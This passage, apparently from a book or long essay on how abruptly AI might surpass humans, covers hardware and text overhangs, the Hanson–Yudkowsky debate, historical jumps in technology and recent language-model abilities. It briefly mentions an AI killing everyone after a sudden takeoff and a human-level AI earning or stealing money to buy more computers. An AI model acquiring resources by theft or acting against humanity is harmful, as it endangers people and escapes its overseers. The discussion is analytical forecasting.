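Even if nobody can easily improve a new AI's algorithms, its developers might give it more knowledge or more computers. Bostrom used the term *overhang* for unused computing power, text or techniques that a new system could exploit at once. He thought ready-made improvements to algorithms were possible but perhaps less likely than an overhang of computing power or text (p. 73).

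His example of a text overhang starts from TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted simple facts from 500 million web pages (p. 71). He imagined a distant successor that reads as fast as TextRunner and understands as much as a ten-year-old child. It thinks much faster than an adult and remembers more, but knows much less, so it might be about as capable as a person. Within a few weeks it reads and masters everything in the Library of Congress, and becomes at least weakly superintelligent. Bostrom wrote that this requires the AI to reach human level before it has had access to all that text or been able to digest it.

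A comment in the reading group asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet already, while it was still stupid and learning how to read. Language models did learn to read this way, and they used up much of the text on the way to human level. Someone reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need about 5,000 years to get through GPT-3's training text, yet GPT-3 was far from human level. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published chat between the two, Yudkowsky called its generality "weirdly shallow" and judged it less smart than a chimpanzee.

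A text overhang could still exist in the other form that Bostrom allowed, in which an AI has the text but can't digest it. A model that needs thousands of years' worth of reading evidently learns less from each page than a good student does. If someone found a way for a model to learn as efficiently as the student, it might get much more from the same text on a second pass. A commenter in the reading group suggested that AI below human level might be unable to read properly until someone found the right algorithm, but added that one would then have to explain why the ability to read arrived suddenly. The unread text couldn't explain that, though it would make the resulting jump larger.

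Another commenter doubted how much reading alone would teach, arguing that real learning comes from practice, setbacks and thinking about what went wrong. The commenter gave the example of a ten-year-old who had memorised every surgical textbook but would still be a poor surgeon.

Bostrom's argument about a hardware overhang is similar. Once human-level software exists, its owners can buy more computers to run it faster or in more copies (pp. 72–73). He estimated that if the first system ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would be enough to expand it by a factor of thousands. Specially designed chips might make it another ten to a hundred times more powerful, but building new chip factories would take years.

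Much the same objection applies to hardware as to text. If hardware is cheap and helps, people will already be using a lot of it. Bostrom allowed for this, writing on page 77 that the first human-level AI might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, which nobody could cheaply expand. Language models have developed this way, as developers spent more and more on training while the models were still below human level. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* builds this into a model in which spending on hardware and software speeds up as human-level AI approaches. If a training run already costs a billion dollars, expanding it a thousandfold at the same prices would cost a trillion.

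A comment in the reading group suggested that an AI could get round this once it reached human level, by earning or stealing the money for more computers. But the comment added that this would matter only for a tiny group working in a basement, since a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would already have the resources.

The case for a hardware overhang is stronger for running AI than for training it. Running a network takes about two operations per weight per token, compared with six in training. The compute used to train GPT-3 could therefore generate about 900 billion tokens, three times as many as the model was trained on. A person who talks without a break for eight hours produces about 100,000 tokens. If the training took a month, the same machines could in principle match the output of 300,000 people talking that much every day for the next month. A laboratory that trained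 the first human-level AI would have a large workforce almost at once.

AI Impacts replied that this is true of nearly all software. A company that writes a better audio player can copy it to millions of machines immediately, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. In the same way, 300,000 copies of a new AI would replace 300,000 copies of last year's. Copying would make a jump in quality matter more, but could hardly produce one by itself.

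### Many small insights or a few large ones

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a few ideas could make so much difference. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in 2008, and their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson's example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. It had most of the big ideas years before anyone else, and worked on the sort of tools that might improve themselves. But it never became radically productive, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

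Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools, he wrote, also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. If AI is like this, its performance would not jump just because the effects of its parts multiply. A thousand ideas that each improve performance by half a percent would together multiply it by almost 150, but no single one would make much difference.

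Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart's team differed from earlier cases in which something new did take over the world, such as human brains. He answered that successes build on one another, and that what matters is how quickly a competitor can turn its output into better tools for itself. This answer relies on self-improvement more than on a late insight. Hanson did accept that a few crucial choices can sometimes decide the quality of a product. He called this "lumpy design" and listed it among the factors that let one competitor get far ahead of the others. The two men therefore disagreed about how lumpy AI would be, and a single historical case can't settle that.

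In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to explain how a small change can have a large effect. A reactor's behaviour depends on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. As the physicist Enrico Fermi pulled out a control rod six inches at a time, the radiation rose at each step and then levelled off. When he pulled it out another twelve inches, this average reached 1.0006 and the radiation doubled every two minutes. By the time Fermi shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, the radiation had doubled about fourteen times, an increase of about 16,000-fold.

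Yudkowsky said that he was not arguing from analogy. But the example shows that a threshold can be crossed without a new idea at the last minute, since Fermi only moved a rod and had calculated in advance what would happen. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve itself might likewise pass a threshold just because someone ran it on far more computers (p. 39), though he saw little hope of estimating how likely that was.

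A late idea has a larger role in the paper's most extreme scenario, in which one AI leaves all the others behind. There, the leading project passes the threshold because of a basic improvement to its algorithm that it hasn't shared with anyone (p. 68). Yudkowsky leaned towards this scenario, mainly because he expected large gains from self-improvement. But open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their authors shared improvements, and this, together with Hanson's arguments, persuaded him that a world of many AIs trading ideas was "not completely unthinkable" (p. 71).

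### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will usually make the worse version first. He therefore expected very powerful AI to precede incredibly powerful AI, and he thought the earlier version would change the world almost as much. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Neither doubling has happened yet.

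In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky accepted that there would be earlier versions but denied that they would be nearly as useful. An hour before the Chicago reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining and produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these did not fly at a fifth of its speed. An AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights, Yudkowsky wrote, need not have 95 percent of the later system's intelligence. In the earlier illustration, averaging twenty parts with one close to zero gives 95 percent, but if the parts multiply, the system may have only 1 percent. Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, without first doubling in four years.

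Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between chimpanzees and people. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology that humans have, but less than 10 percent of the effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness. The ability to do science was a side effect, and it appeared quickly because evolution had not selected for it earlier. He argued that AI developers want usefulness from the start, so they will build useful systems at every stage. AI Impacts gave a similar answer and added that people may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets groups share what their members discover.

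Yudkowsky had considered that last point in 2013 (pp. 39–43). He agreed that language might have brought a one-time gain, but thought it unlikely that a species as young as ours had already passed every such threshold. For example, people can't copy skills directly into one another's heads or rewrite the workings of their own brains. In 2021 he replied to Christiano that evolution works by small genetic changes, so the human case suggests that a small change in design can open up many new abilities at once. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also criticises Christiano's answer, though its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

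The two explanations of the human case lead to different expectations about AI. If Christiano is right, breeding chimpanzees for usefulness could have produced a long series of animals between chimpanzees and people, each a little better at engineering than the last. If Yudkowsky is right, most of those animals would have been useless, because building a reactor takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and only a very general mind can learn them all.

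Yudkowsky made one concession that matters for language models, granting that the usual way of training neural networks goes somewhat further in the direction Christiano expected, at least for systems made entirely of large stacks of transformers. Such systems can cover many subjects by learning shallow patterns from enormous amounts of data, and so become broad before they become deep. But he thought a deeper kind of generality remained undiscovered, and that researchers might find it before the shallow systems had much effect on the economy.

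## How often a single idea has caused a jump in a technology

Hanson and Yudkowsky each chose an example that supports his own view, Engelbart's laboratory for Hanson and the Chicago reactor for Yudkowsky. Counting jumps across many technologies better shows how common they are. The size of a jump is again the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

One count of such jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020. It measured each jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years since the previous record, because records come at irregular intervals. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising 2 units a year, a new machine that takes it to 800 makes 100 years' worth of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts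 called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new record well outside any plausible continuation.

How many years ahead of trend a jump is depends heavily on the curve one draws through the earlier records. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. Early nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If explosives had kept improving by the same percentage each year, getting from 2 to 4,500 would have taken roughly 5,600 years (AI Impacts' own figure is about 7,000). If they had kept gaining the same amount each year, it would have taken about 3 million. The jump is enormous either way, but the choice of curve matters more in other cases. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend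 in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that seems closer to how warships had been growing.

### Ten large jumps and their causes

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of jumps in technology, many of them from friends and from strangers on Facebook and Quora, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It also offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples. When the magazine Discover reported on the rewards, AI Impacts had listed only two large jumps.

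*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years' progress, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred. Twelve trends, or 32 percent, had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of these jumps, and the paper discusses each event.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Likely reason |
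|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Existing technology at last spanned the ocean |
| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed within weeks |
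| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft range reached the width of the ocean |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 | New design theory and a very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New physics, a threshold and huge spending |
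| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 | A missile must be very fast to go that far |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | New class of materials |

New ideas seem to have been important in at most three of these cases: the bridge, the bomb and the superconductor. Grace left open whether insights cause more jumps than steady work along known lines.

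The Atlantic flight shows how steady work can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been some six years ahead of the trend, too few to count as even a moderate jump. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the ocean. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record reflected all of that extra speed at once. Anyone who followed aircraft speed and range separately could have seen the jump coming, as with Bostrom's AI whose general part improves unnoticed behind a specialised one.

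Superconductors are the best example of a late insight. They carry electricity without any resistance, but only when they are very cold. Physicists took a theory from 1957 to mean that none could work above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller gave up on the usual metal alloys and tried ceramics that contained copper and oxygen. In 1986 they found one that worked at around 30 kelvin, a gain equal to 26 years of progress at the previous rate, though Grace didn't consider that gain robust. A year later a similar material worked above 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125. The first ceramic was only slightly better than the old materials, and the big jump came over about a year as researchers explored the new class.

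Many famous inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin doesn't seem to have been much more effective against syphilis than the previous drug, though it was far less unpleasant to take. After the printing press arrived, the number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, but AI Impacts found no robust jump in output. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a jump. Grace warned that this was a quick observation, but if it holds, a jump often begins a period of faster progress.

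### How far the count applies to AI

On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year. At that rate, a given measure has about a 3 percent chance of such a jump over thirty years. AI Impacts picked trends in which it suspected jumps, so the true rate for technology in general is probably lower, and it called its results a loose upper bound. But some of the trends cover thousands of years with few records, which lowers the yearly average. Most of the jumps it found came after 1800.

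The ten events are also less varied than they look, since four of them involve speed across the Atlantic. The researchers often had to rely on poor data and their own judgment. Grace expected more work to change some details, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three events.

AI Impacts found 4.6 jumps per trend in features of products, such as the size of a ship, but only 0.7 per trend in everything else. A feature can jump because someone sacrifices other things for it. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was inaccurate and wore out its barrels quickly. Even nuclear weapons weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive power, though AI Impacts had only weak evidence on cost. Ability across the whole range of intellectual tasks is much broader than a feature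 like altitude, so one would expect it to jump less often. The only two AI trends AI Impacts studied, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years' progress.

In a separate assessment of human-level AI, first published in 2018, AI Impacts examined eleven arguments that AI is a special case. None convinced the group that a large jump was more likely than in other technologies, but it considered the question open. One argument was that a new kind of thing can start high. The width of aeroplanes, for example, went from zero to 40 feet with the first one. Human-level AI might similarly start high on an important measure that had always been zero. AI Impacts replied that an important new ability would almost always affect some older and broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. It argued that a new ability that caused no jump in such a measure would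 not matter much.

AI Impacts also said it would need two things to take seriously the idea that intelligence is one simple algorithm: a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple for an invention, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The count of past jumps can't provide that evidence, because the researchers didn't sort inventions by simplicity.

The assessment called jumps extremely rare when the group had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. By April 2020 the group had found 63 events that caused a jump, though most were not robust, and Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought. So the assessment probably started from too low an estimate of how often jumps occur.

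Another objection is that technologies tend to jump more when they are young. The first few improvements to the aeroplane took it from short hops to real journeys, whereas airliners now change little from one year to the next. If human-level AI comes from a few new ideas, it will be a young technology when it arrives, and averages over long trends will understate the chance of a jump. The objection is much weaker if human-level AI comes from further work on existing systems.

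### Rutherford, Szilard and the chain reaction

Russell's main historical example is the nuclear chain reaction. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk, and thought of the chain reaction. Russell wrote that the problem of releasing nuclear energy went "from impossible to essentially solved" in less than 24 hours, and concluded that it is foolhardy to bet against human ingenuity.

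Rutherford was partly right. As the physics blog Backreaction (2011) points out, he was talking about reactions that physicists set off by firing protons at atoms with an accelerator. That method is hopeless as a source of power because it uses far more energy than it releases. But a biography also quotes him as believing that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value, and he was wrong about that.

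Szilard described his idea in *Reminiscences* (1968), which his widow and a colleague edited from tape recordings. He gave no date for the walk, so it may not have happened within a day of the speech. As he crossed a street, it occurred to him that if someone could find an element whose atoms split when they absorb one neutron and give off two, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. Each of the two neutrons would split another atom, giving four neutrons, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons would escape through the surface before they hit anything.

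In 1933 nobody knew of an element that could sustain a chain reaction, and Szilard did not see how to find one. He first suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of the helium atom was wrong, which made beryllium look unstable. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent that set out the laws of a chain reaction, including the need for a minimum mass, but he still had no material that would work. He planned to hire someone to test all 92 elements one by one. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the £2,000 Szilard needed and failed. Szilard carried on by himself and ruled out indium in 1938. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent, to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work.

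That same month, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann got a puzzling result from uranium. APS's *December 1938* recounts that over Christmas the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, which is called nuclear fission. Szilard heard the news in January, realized at once that the fragments should give off neutrons, and cancelled his letter. On March 3, 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an experiment that took one afternoon.

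A great deal of work remained after the discovery of fission. Szilard and Fermi first thought that uranium and ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visiting physicist corrected them. In July 1939, Szilard calculated that graphite would be better than water. The National Park Service dates the first working reactor to December 2, 1942, and the first test of an atomic bomb to July 16, 1945. By then the bomb project had grown to more than 30 sites and over 100,000 workers, according to the National WWII Museum's *'Destroyer of Worlds'*. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, counted five years from Szilard's idea to the discovery of fission, nine to the reactor and twelve to the use of the bomb.

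*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves out the years between Szilard's idea and the discovery of fission. It goes straight from his walk in London to a conversation in which Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 percent. In Szilard's account, that conversation took place in 1939, after he had learned of fission.

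The gap could have been much shorter, which supports Russell's argument that breakthroughs are unpredictable. Fermi's group in Rome split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons in 1934, but did not realize it. In *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, Segrè (1989), who took part, described the nearly five years of confusion that followed as a comedy of errors. Holden (1989) recounts in *A Brief History of the Delayed Discovery of Nuclear Fission* that one paper suggested almost immediately that the atoms were splitting, but no one took it seriously, including its author. If Weizmann had found the £2,000, Szilard's assistant might have reached uranium by 1935. Someone trying to forecast the bomb in 1934 could not have known whether the missing discovery was one experiment away or did not exist.

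The case also supports Abruptness to some extent, since explosive power jumped in 1945 by the equivalent of thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. A lump of uranium that is too small produces no nuclear explosion at all, so there was no series of slightly weaker nuclear bombs beforehand. But the jump came almost twelve years after Szilard's idea and more than six after the discovery of fission, at the end of an enormous engineering project. Szilard himself gave up on the problem five years after his idea, so "essentially solved" is a poor description of it. Developers might turn a new idea about AI into a working system much faster, because they can often try it on computers they already own, while the bomb's builders had to construct factories to make its fuel. That would be a reason to expect a short delay in AI, but it doesn't come from the history of the bomb.

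## Whether language models have acquired the abilities on Russell's list

Szilard knew what property his element needed, so he could have tested candidates even though he had no idea when one would be found. Language models can be tested in a similar way for the four abilities Russell said were missing. He gave a task or a standard for three of them, and for the fourth, managing mental activity, he described what nobody could yet do. On page 9, Russell called machines intelligent "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives". By that definition, a language model's intelligence depends on how well it performs, whatever goes on inside it.

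### Language and common sense

Russell's roller-skate question is typical of the exams that the program Aristo was built to pass. He mentioned the project, at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, on page 80 as one of the serious efforts to improve machine reading. Aristo could answer most such questions by September 2019, weeks before his book came out. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that it got 91.6 percent of the eighth-grade test questions right (109 of 119) and more than 83 percent of the twelfth-grade ones. In 2016 the best system had managed 59.3 percent on an eighth-grade exam. Aristo also averaged 92.8 percent on three recent fourth-grade exams that the team had not used to build it.

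The team left out questions that had diagrams or needed a written answer, so the eighth-grade score covers only about a quarter of the exam. Aristo may also have found a shortcut, like the image networks that recognised objects from the background. To check, Clark and colleagues trained a version that saw the answer options but not the question. It scored 38 percent, against 25 percent for guessing, so the options alone helped, but not very much. When the team added wrong options chosen to fool Aristo, its scores fell by about 10 percent. The team did not claim that Aristo answered questions the way a person does.

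Aristo combined eight methods, including searching for matching sentences and reasoning over extracted facts, but most of its success came from two early language models. By learning to predict text, these models had escaped the circular problem that reading requires knowledge and knowledge comes from reading.

NELL got stuck in that circle because it used its own conclusions to interpret the next text, so its mistakes spread. A language model's training program instead compares each of the model's guesses with what a person actually wrote. Suppose the text is "They skated on the blacktop because the gravel was too rough". A model that has wrongly learned that gravel is smooth might give "rough" a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.9. A model without that error might give it 0.4, for a loss of 0.9. The error raises the loss in every passage where it matters, and each time training adjusts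 the weights slightly to reduce it.

Knowledge still helps reading and reading still adds knowledge, as Russell hoped. But a weak model doesn't get worse by reading, as the sentence-voting program in the earlier example did below a certain point, because the text supplies the right answer however bad the model is. Developers also didn't have to enter facts about gravel by hand. However, the method teaches a model what people write, including their misconceptions. If developers trained mostly on unchecked text from earlier models, NELL's problem could return.

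Russell's other task, to forecast Nixon's impeachment from documents up to the end of 1973, is harder to score. Today's models were trained on thousands of accounts of Nixon's resignation in August 1974, so a correct answer would be little evidence that they can forecast. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 1974, or a political question that is still open. A prompt of a million tokens holds about eight ordinary books, and the Watergate record is far larger, so the model would also have to search the record, take notes and go back to its sources.

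Models now do work of that sort. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that its AI could carry out a well-defined research task that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with a person directing it and steering it when necessary. Such a task seems at least as demanding as the Watergate assessment, though it doesn't test political judgment.

Some critics say that all this is imitation. Since 2021 they have called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models string together likely words without any grasp of what the words refer to. Because a model has never skated or touched gravel, they argue, it connects "rough" only to other words and answers correctly because it has seen similar passages. The models' errors seemed to support this view. Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, complained that generative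 AIs made strange mistakes without noticing them and failed to use common sense.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. There was no earlier proof to copy, so the result is evidence that language models can do more than imitate. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (the title is a joke) that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks the logic of every step.

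This is a good answer to the claim that models only recombine what they have read. It is less useful on common sense, since mathematics suits a system that knows the world through text. In an interview by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that models still have worse judgment than people in some areas and can't check their own work well enough. He said that people are amazed by each new model, but then "it starts to feel dumb after a month or so". But his complaints are about research and engineering work, which is far beyond what Russell asked for under this heading, and language models have acquired the first ability on his list.

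### Cumulative learning of concepts and theories

Training on text also gave language models part of the second item. A model trained on text about commuting can identify a baseball game as relevant to traffic on the Bay Bridge and black holes as irrelevant, so engineers no longer have to pick the relevant data for it. Russell called this background knowledge an overhypothesis.

A model can also pick up something new from its prompt. Given "pots → stop, loop → pool, trap → part, war →", a capable model will continue with "raw", though nobody has told it to reverse the letters and its weights haven't changed. The network's calculations for each token use its results for all the earlier tokens, so the three examples change what it computes at the end. Developers didn't program this ability. Many documents, such as glossaries, tables and exercises with answers, set up a pattern and then continue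 it. A model that works out the pattern from the beginning of a document predicts the rest better, and training rewards better prediction.

A language model can learn from three examples in a prompt, while training might need thousands. In the same way, it could read a record of backgammon games and define "doubles". But it doesn't retain what it learned after the conversation ends.

#### Why the weights stay fixed

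The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it. Researchers use the term *continual learning* for lasting learning that preserves earlier skills. The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task damages old skills.

A network with two weights can show how learning a new skill erases an old one. Suppose the old skill works whenever the weights add up to 2, and both are currently 1. The new skill needs the first weight to be 3. Training on the new skill alone raises the first weight to 3 but leaves the second at 1, because the second has no effect on the new task's loss. The weights now add up to 4, so the old skill no longer works. Weights of 3 and −1 would have worked for both skills.

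One solution is to mix in examples of the old skill, which moves the weights to 3 and −1. Another is to allow only changes that don't affect the old skill. If the new skill instead requires the first weight to exceed the second by 2, training moves the weights to 2 and 0 without ever changing their sum. Some methods for language models force the updates for different tasks into separate directions for this reason.

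*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how well such methods work. Models of up to 10 billion weights learned new text with almost no loss on the old when researchers mixed in a small share of the original text and used a suitable schedule for the size of the training steps. Without such measures, repeated rounds of training reduced models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Among models with one to seven billion weights, larger ones forgot more. Some of the knowledge that seemed lost was still there, and researchers could recover it.

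Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on examples written by others. Hou and colleagues report an explanation based on how far the new model's answers move from the old one's. The usual measure of this distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible answers, where *p* is an answer's new probability and *q* its old one. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60 percent of the time, correctly in its own style 30 percent, and correctly in a textbook's style 10 percent. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct styles, so the model might keep their 3-to-1 ratio and end at 75 and 25 percent, a distance of 0.92. A model trained only on textbook answers ends at 100 percent textbook style, a distance of 2.30. Both new models are always right, but the second changed much more than it needed to, which probably harmed its other skills.

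Developers also have practical reasons to freeze a model. Millions of people use the same weights, so a mistake or a secret learned from one user could reach the others. Further training can also weaken the safety behaviour that developers test before release. Most lasting learning therefore happens when a company trains the next version of a model.

#### Notes and memories

In the meantime, models keep written notes. The practice imagined earlier, in which a laboratory's AI keeps a diary and rereads it every morning, is now close to ordinary. A program around the model stores facts, past conversations and lessons from failed attempts, and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. These notes are easy to write, and people can read and correct them, but they help only if the model finds the right one.

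Longer prompts won't remove the need for better learning. A million tokens is about ten days of speech at eight hours a day, and models make uneven use of text that long. When the prompt fills up, the model has to summarise it. Hou and colleagues describe a case in which the summary left out the reason for a hard-won improvement, and the improvement was then undone without anyone noticing.

Science also accumulates through notes, and by Russell's account, later scientists had only the writings of earlier ones. But a student spends years turning those writings into lasting skills and intuitions, whereas a model with fixed weights begins each project with more notes but the same skills.

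Researchers are trying several ways around this. In *test-time training*, a model adjusts some of its weights while it reads a long text or attempts a set of problems. In one version, the model answers each problem several times and trains on the majority answer as if it were correct. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, published in November 2026 by a team led by Jiajun Fan, describes a model with 27 billion weights that examined its graded answers, edited its own weights without any training, and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on new problems. The edit corrected a bad habit but did not teach the model a new subject. Smaller models in one family made no edit or damaged themselves. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system closer to everyday learning, which trains on feedback from its work and rehearses earlier experiences to limit forgetting.

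None of this matches the way an employee gets better at a job over a year. In the September interview by Patel, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, still said the field might fail to solve continual learning, though he thought the bleak scenario he was describing was unlikely.

#### New concepts

Models have done much better at inventing concepts, which Russell thought was perhaps the more important problem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is extremely hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof introduces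 "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

A code in this sense is a long string of bits that encodes a solution and can be checked by reading only a few of them. The *long code*, a standard tool, represents a number from 1 to *n* by listing the bit at that position in every string of *n* bits. For *n* = 10, it is 1,024 bits long. A *noise test* compares the entry for one string with the entry for a copy in which a few bits have flipped. If each bit flips with a probability of 5 percent, the two entries in a genuine long code match 95 percent of the time. Moshkovitz wrote that the new code was a strange recursive construction, different from both the long code and a known shorter one.

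This is much harder than defining doubles in backgammon. The release included another unfamiliar method, a way to multiply *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps instead of about *n*^2.373. According to Aaronson, it takes a completely different approach from earlier methods.

For Russell, though, a concept matters because later work can build on it. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and Aaronson wrote the day after the release that people apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. But when Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra about the properties of one component, it pieced them together from statements scattered through the paper. So other models can probably use the new code even if people find it hard to understand. Moshkovitz also suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

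Language models have partly acquired the second ability on Russell's list. They can invent concepts, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the result. They can't yet match ordinary people at learning that lasts, which was the easier of Russell's two standards.

### Discovering actions

As Russell noted, people pass on their library of high-level actions partly through language, so a system that learned the language might also acquire much of the library. This seems to have happened for work done at a computer. Recipes, manuals, project plans and computer programs all describe large actions in terms of smaller ones. A model that can predict such texts can describe the steps in publishing a report, such as writing it, checking it and sending it to the printer, and what each step involves.

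Developers use this knowledge by running the model in a loop, as an *agent*. A surrounding program gives it a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model chooses the next step. If the goal is to make a slow website faster, the model might list four subtasks: measure the loading time, find the cause, change the code and test it. It works out the commands for measuring when it reaches that step, and leaves the code change vague until it has found the cause. It may also give subtasks to other copies of itself. This is much like the planning Russell described, in which only the next action has to be exact.

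By September 2026, agents were doing much of AI companies' own research in this way. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that Anthropic estimated its model Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development. By "leading", the company meant that Claude could complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", under human supervision. At OpenAI, according to Liberty, agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. The amount of work agents do doesn't show how good it is, but agents that could not break down a large task would be of little use for research.

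Agents can also add to the library. Voyager, a 2023 system that plays the video game *Minecraft*, writes a short program for each new skill and stores it. It can then use that program as a single step in a more complicated one, so a long sequence of movements becomes "make a pickaxe", which can later be one line in a plan for mining iron. Hou and colleagues also describe newer systems that use rewards to decide which skills to keep and improve, and one that eventually trains its stored skills into the model's weights.

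But people have written a great deal about *Minecraft*, so a language model's training data already includes explanations of what a pickaxe is for. Russell's test was whether a robot that at first can only send currents to its motors could discover for itself that standing up is worth doing.

Researchers had made partial progress on this before Russell's book came out. In 2018 Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained simulated robots with no reward for any particular movement. The program gives the robot a randomly chosen skill number, and a second network predicts the number from the robot's behaviour. The robot's reward is ln *q* − ln *p*, where *q* is the probability that the second network gives to the right number and *p* is the probability of getting it by chance. With ten skills, *p* is 0.1. If the robot does the same thing whatever its number, *q* is also 0.1 and the reward is zero.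 If *q* is 0.9, the reward is about 2.2. The robots developed varied behaviours, including walking and jumping, because these are easy to tell apart.

The method rewards a robot for behaving distinctively, so it can also reward falling on the left side and falling on the right side, which are easy to tell apart. It has no way to measure whether being upright is useful for other things, which is what Russell cared about.

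The trainer who has to know what standing up means can be a language model instead of a person, although the model learned about standing up from people. In 2023, researchers led by Nvidia had GPT-4 write the reward programs for simulated robots, and its rewards worked better than those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks.

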